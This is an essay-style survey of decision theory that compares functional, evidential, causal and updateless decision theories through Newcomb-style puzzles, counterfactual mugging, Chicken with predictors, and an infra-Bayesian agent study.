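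FDT and EDT also give different recommendations in a case of blackmail where the tickle defence doesn't help. A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who never lies or errs learns the truth. He sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Once the letter has arrived, paying is a sure sign that she has no termites, so EDT values paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000, and recommends paying. FDT compares policies instead. If the prior probability of termites is t, a policy of refusing loses her $1,000,000 with probability t. A policy of paying carries the same risk and also loses her $1,000 with probability 1 − t, so FDT recommends refusing. CDT also recommends refusing, because paying can't remove termites.

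Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, present FDT as a solution to counterexamples to CDT and EDT. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Death in Damascus, survival is worth $1,000,000 and the journey to Aleppo costs $1,000. If the man's decision function outputs "go", Death's book names Aleppo, and if it outputs "stay", the book names Damascus. He dies either way, so he stays and saves the $1,000. If someone offers him a truly random coin for $1, he buys it, because using it is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = $499,499. His beliefs about where he will go don't enter the calculation, so he doesn't change his mind as he deliberates.

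### Acting as if one had not looked

In Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the agent can see the $1,000,000 before it chooses. CDT and EDT both tell it to take both boxes. A functional agent uses the observation only to identify that it is setting its output for seeing a full box. Suppose it would take both boxes if it saw that the million-dollar box was empty. Setting the output to "one box" is then worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010, and setting it to "both" is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. The agent therefore takes only the box with the $1,000,000, even though it can see the $1,000 in the other.

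Yudkowsky and Soares compare this result, which many people find absurd, to a case from Derek Parfit that has the same structure but in which intuition often goes the other way. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers it a lift to the city if it will pay her $1,000 when they arrive. She can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. If the agent values its life at $1,000,000, a policy of paying is worth −0.99 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 = −10,990, and a policy of refusing is worth −0.99 × 1,000,000 = −990,000. Once it is safely in the city, an agent that follows CDT or EDT will keep the money.

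Updateless decision theory, which grew out of a 2009 proposal by Wei Dai, generalises this. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility according to its prior, and follows it whatever it later observes. The usual illustration is counterfactual mugging. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided that the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. Before the toss, the expected value of a policy of paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. The updateless agent therefore pays after tails, even though paying then only loses it $100.

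Yudkowsky and Soares argue that agents who follow CDT or EDT would bind themselves to such policies if they had the chance. They think a good theory should let an agent follow the same policies without a binding contract or advance warning. Causal theorists can reply, as they do to Newcomb's problem, that a disposition worth acquiring may still produce an irrational act.

### When the prediction has already failed

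This approach does badly when the predictor makes a mistake. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a blackmailer can run a computer program that will publish a secret unless the agent wires her $1,000. Publication would cost the agent $1,000,000. The blackmailer runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. Refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so an agent that follows FDT refuses. But if that agent receives the demand, it knows that the blackmailer has made one of her rare mistakes, and it still gives up $1,000,000 to save $1,000.

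The philosopher William MacAskill raises a similar objection with a case he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. It can see that the left box contains a bomb that will kill it if it takes that box, and that the right box is empty. Taking the right box costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb in the left box because she expected the agent to take the right one. If she had expected it to take the left box, she would have put no bomb there. FDT recommends the left box, because an agent whose policy is to take it will almost never find a bomb inside.

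In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) is wrong. In one of his cases, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore recommends that he have a child, even though he already exists whatever he does.

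Yudkowsky and Soares defend such advice by its results across all the situations an agent might face. They claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves. They concede that fairness is hard to define, because someone could punish everyone who acts as an FDT agent would, and an FDT agent would then always lose. Critics like MacAskill don't accept the average result as the right measure. They can agree that going left is the better policy but deny that an agent who can see the bomb has any reason to follow it.

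### What counts as the same algorithm?

FDT also needs a fact about which things depend on the agent's function, and MacAskill doubts that there always is one. Suppose a foreign calculator prints a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two machines seem to run the same algorithm if the foreign users read the minus sign as a plus, but they run different algorithms if the users read it as a minus. Nothing inside the machines determines which algorithm the foreign one runs. If subjunctive dependence works this way, whether an agent should take one box could depend on how somebody reads the predictor's notes.

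To the general worry, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people already notice when someone is predicting them and can think about what follows from that. They consider the remaining difficulty technical, but say that working out the structure of subjunctive dependence from evidence may be the theory's largest open problem.

A change of model makes the problem harder. In the full version of the formula, the function takes the agent's world-model as an input, so the agent sets F(M, x), its output given model M and observation x. Suppose the predictor studied the agent on Monday, and on Tuesday the agent first considers that the notes might be counterfeit. Her prediction depends on the function's output with Monday's model, but the agent now sets the output with Tuesday's model. These are different variables, and the theory doesn't specify how closely they are related.

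With the usual prizes, a weak connection is enough, because Sjölander's threshold of 0.1% applies here too. If the boxes held $1 and $10, the threshold would be 10%, and the agent would need to know much more about how its two models are related.

### Policy-based CDT and sequences of choices

An agent can evaluate policies without logical counterfactuals. Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, proposes policy-based causal decision theory. Barnett thinks CDT is right to consider only causal dependence, but wrong to ignore predictors and simulations, which respond to what an agent would do in a given situation. The theory therefore includes the agent's policy in the causal graph, much as the upstream policy graph did.

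Barnett discusses what a policy is and when it exists, and a causal theorist will question both. If the policy exists before the prediction, the agent facing the boxes seems too late to set it. If it begins to exist only when the agent chooses, it can't cause the prediction. The theory also has the agent choose without conditioning on some of its observations. Barnett considers this a virtue when an agent has to give reliable assurances, as it does to the driver in the desert.

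Choosing a policy can also mean planning a series of acts. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an agent that acts, receives a percept and acts again, while a hidden state influences both its acts and its percepts. The paper gives two natural ways to extend EDT to this setting. The agent can predict its next percept by conditioning on its next act alone, or on its whole future policy.

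The two versions can disagree. In one example, a parasite makes people ill and also makes them want to pet kittens. An agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and it may meet a kitten later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all people have the parasite but only 20% of those who leave kittens alone do, that the illness is a loss of 10, and that paying the doctor is a loss of 4. A policy-evidential agent that conditions on its policy of leaving kittens alone expects to lose only 2 without the doctor, so it skips the doctor, even though it may never meet a kitten. An agent that conditions only on skipping the doctor expects to lose 5, so it goes.

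CDT extends to sequential decisions in only one way, because Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole future policy gives the same prediction for the next percept as intervening on the next act alone. Intervening on a later act gives no evidence about the hidden state and can't change an earlier percept.

This result does not rule out Barnett's theory, because the two treat policies differently. In Everitt and colleagues' model, intervening on a policy means setting each act when its time comes, so the intervention cannot affect a prediction that has already been made. In Barnett's theory, predictors respond to the policy. Timing still matters to Everitt and colleagues' causal agent. It would pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes, but only if it can sign before the prediction. The contract would make taking one box the better choice, so with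 a 99% accurate predictor the agent could expect $690,000 after paying for the contract, compared with $11,000 without it.

### When the prior left a possibility out

An updateless agent relies on its prior permanently, so a gap in the prior can do lasting damage. Macé, Clifton and Kollin examine this in *Open-minded updatelessness* with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice plays against a predictor who foresees her policy and chooses his best reply to it. She sees his move before she makes hers. She gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if both dare.

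If Alice's policy is to dare whatever the predictor does, he swerves to avoid a crash and she gets 0. If her policy is to swerve when he dares, he dares and she gets −1. So she commits to daring.

But suppose some predictors are crazy and dare no matter what she does. Let p be Alice's prior probability that she faces one of them. Always daring is worth −10p, because she crashes only against a crazy predictor. Swerving when he dares is worth −1, because both kinds of predictor then dare. She should swerve if p is above 0.1.

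In the difficult case, Alice has never thought of crazy predictors when she makes her commitment. She then sees her opponent dare, which her model had ruled out, and the possibility occurs to her. Macé and colleagues distinguish three ways to be updateless at this point. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its old policy. An open-minded agent replaces its prior with the one it should have had at the start, by its present lights, and follows the policy that was best by that prior. An unexploitable open-minded agent does the same unless an opponent could profit by making it aware of something, in which case it keeps its old policy. If the revised prior gives crazy predictors a probability of 0.5, the results are as follows:

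| Version | What Alice does when he dares | Value by the revised prior | Result against an ordinary predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | Dares | −5 | 0 |
| Open-minded | Swerves | −1 | −1 |
| Unexploitable open-minded | Dares | −5 | 0 |

The ordinary predictor exploits the open-minded Alice. He foresees that if he dares, she will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so he dares.

No policy avoids both problems when p is above 0.1. Alice can't tell the two kinds of predictor apart when they make the same move, so her policy must treat them alike. If she dares, ordinary predictors leave her alone, but under the revised prior she accepts an expected payoff of −10p when swerving would give her −1. Swerving is the best she can do under that prior, but it lets every ordinary predictor gain by frightening her.

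Macé and colleagues prefer the open-minded version that allows some exploitation. They worry that AI systems might commit themselves early to get ahead of rivals, before thinking of everything that matters. They add that the closed-minded version is not always well defined. An old policy may have no instruction for a situation that its author lacked the concepts to describe, so "if I kept to my policy" can fail the possibility test.

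The objection from Bomb still applies to an open-minded agent. Suppose the revised p is only 0.05. Alice's best policy is then to dare, and an ordinary predictor would have foreseen this and swerved. When she sees her opponent dare, she still dares, even though she can conclude that he is crazy and that she will lose 10 by doing so.

### Which prior should the agent have had?

Alice's case depends on p, and the instruction to use the prior she should have had does not determine its value. Reverse Bayesianism wouldn't help, since it fixes only the relative probabilities of the old possibilities. Macé and colleagues explicitly leave the question open, but they suggest that an agent could have principles for assigning a prior to any set of possibilities it becomes aware of. For example, it might estimate how often the processes that produce its opponents would produce a crazy one.

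A simpler principle, which the paper gives as an unrealistic illustration, is to treat all hypotheses as equally likely. This gives p = 1/2 when Alice distinguishes ordinary predictors from crazy ones. If she divides ordinary predictors into ten kinds that behave the same way, p falls to 1/11, or about 0.09, and she should dare. The principle fails the stability test because her choice depends on how finely she describes differences that don't matter.

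Another difficulty is that Alice thought of crazy predictors because she saw somebody dare. The prior she should have had at the start must allow for such predictors without counting what she saw as evidence for them, or she would be updating. It is hard to see how she could do this, since the same event gave her the idea and made it seem likely.

### Demski's defence of open-mindedness

Demski argues that a rigid updateless agent may never learn. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, he imagines that a coin has landed tails and Omega asks the agent for $100 every week, for ever, because of that one toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have given up the $100 after tails. Under the agent's prior, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 a week, so an updateless agent pays every time. After two years, it has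 paid $10,400 because of a coin toss whose result it knew from the start.

Demski suspects that many people who would pay in the first week would feel foolish by the hundredth. He thinks the doubt about paying is stronger if Omega uses a digit of a mathematical constant instead of a coin, because the other result was never possible.

He also describes an agent whose prior gave equal chances to living on Earth and living in Lizard World, where lizards reward agents for having the policy that ordinary updating would recommend. A single counterfactual mugging on Earth is worth 4,950 to an agent that would pay. If the lizards' reward is larger, the updateless agent refuses to pay Omega on Earth, however certain it has become that it doesn't live in Lizard World. Agents need broad priors to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior may include many worlds like Lizard World.

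Demski considers one remedy in which the agent eventually updates on each observation. It would still act on a prior that lagged behind its evidence, so it could pay Omega for a while and then stop. He presents this to show what updatelessness lacks and doesn't insist that rationality requires it.

Demski then imagines a critic who says that an updateless agent gives up money in its actual situation only when it has good reason to. He replies that a reason based on the prior is only as good as the prior. Suppose people want to give an AI their own prior but have narrowed it down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe. They would want the AI to find out which one is right rather than act forever on a 50–50 compromise. Similarly, an agent unsure which prior it should endorse has reason to revise the one it began with.

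This is a strong argument against freezing whatever prior an agent starts with, but it leaves open which discoveries should change the prior. If every discovery did, the agent would become certain of tails and refuse to pay Omega in the first week, and it would no longer be updateless at all. Demski accepts that his position requires a standard for judging one prior more correct than another before the evidence is in, but he doesn't provide one.

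### An infra-Bayesian agent in Newcomb's problem

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent that evaluates policies directly. The agent uses infra-Bayesianism, a framework that separates uncertainty an agent can assign probabilities to from uncertainty it can't. For the second kind, the agent keeps a set of hypotheses and judges each policy by the hypothesis under which that policy does worst. After an observation, it also records the value its policy would have had in the situations the observation ruled out, which keeps its later choices consistent with its earlier plans.

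In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent's policy is a probability r of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1, reads the policy and predicts one box with probability r(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The expected payoff is therefore

10 × [r(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − r)

Increasing r, the probability of taking one box, changes the expected payoff in proportion to 20α − 11, where α is the predictor's accuracy. Taking one box is therefore better when α is above 0.55. With a perfect predictor, always taking one box pays $10 and always taking both pays $1. With a predictor who guesses at random, always taking one box pays $5 on average and always taking both pays $6. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy, switching between two boxes and one at α = 0.55.

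The paper's claim that the agent outperforms classical decision theories overstates this result. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. They discuss what CDT and EDT would recommend but report no simulations of agents that follow either theory, and they acknowledge that EDT also takes one box. Since the agent knew how the predictor worked, its caution about the worst case seems not to have affected its choice. It succeeded because in its model the contents of the box depended on its policy.

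The formula shows why ordinary trial-and-error learning can go wrong in such an environment. The prediction depends on r, not on the act the agent draws. Suppose the predictor is perfect and an agent takes one box half the time. Over many rounds, it averages $5 when it takes one box and $6 when it takes both. An agent that learned the value of each act from its own record would therefore move towards taking both and end up with $1 a round. Aryal and colleagues cite work by James Bell and others, who showed that learners of this type can settle only on ratifiable policies. To discover that $10 was available, an agent has to compare whole policies, and Aryal and colleagues' agent could do so only because its designers had told it how the environment responds.

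Another experiment tested agents with a bad prior. An agent repeatedly chose between two options, and in risky worlds the option that usually gave the higher reward could also cause a catastrophic loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that assumed only 1% were risky had a catastrophe rate of 65%. The rate was 4% both for the infra-Bayesian agent, which did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, and for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did worse because it was cautious. Its median shortfall from the best policy was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

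If Alice judged her policies by the worst case in this way, she wouldn't need a value for p. She could lose 10 by daring but only 1 by swerving, so she would swerve no matter how rare crazy predictors were, and every ordinary predictor would dare. She would still have to think of crazy predictors before she could include them among her hypotheses.
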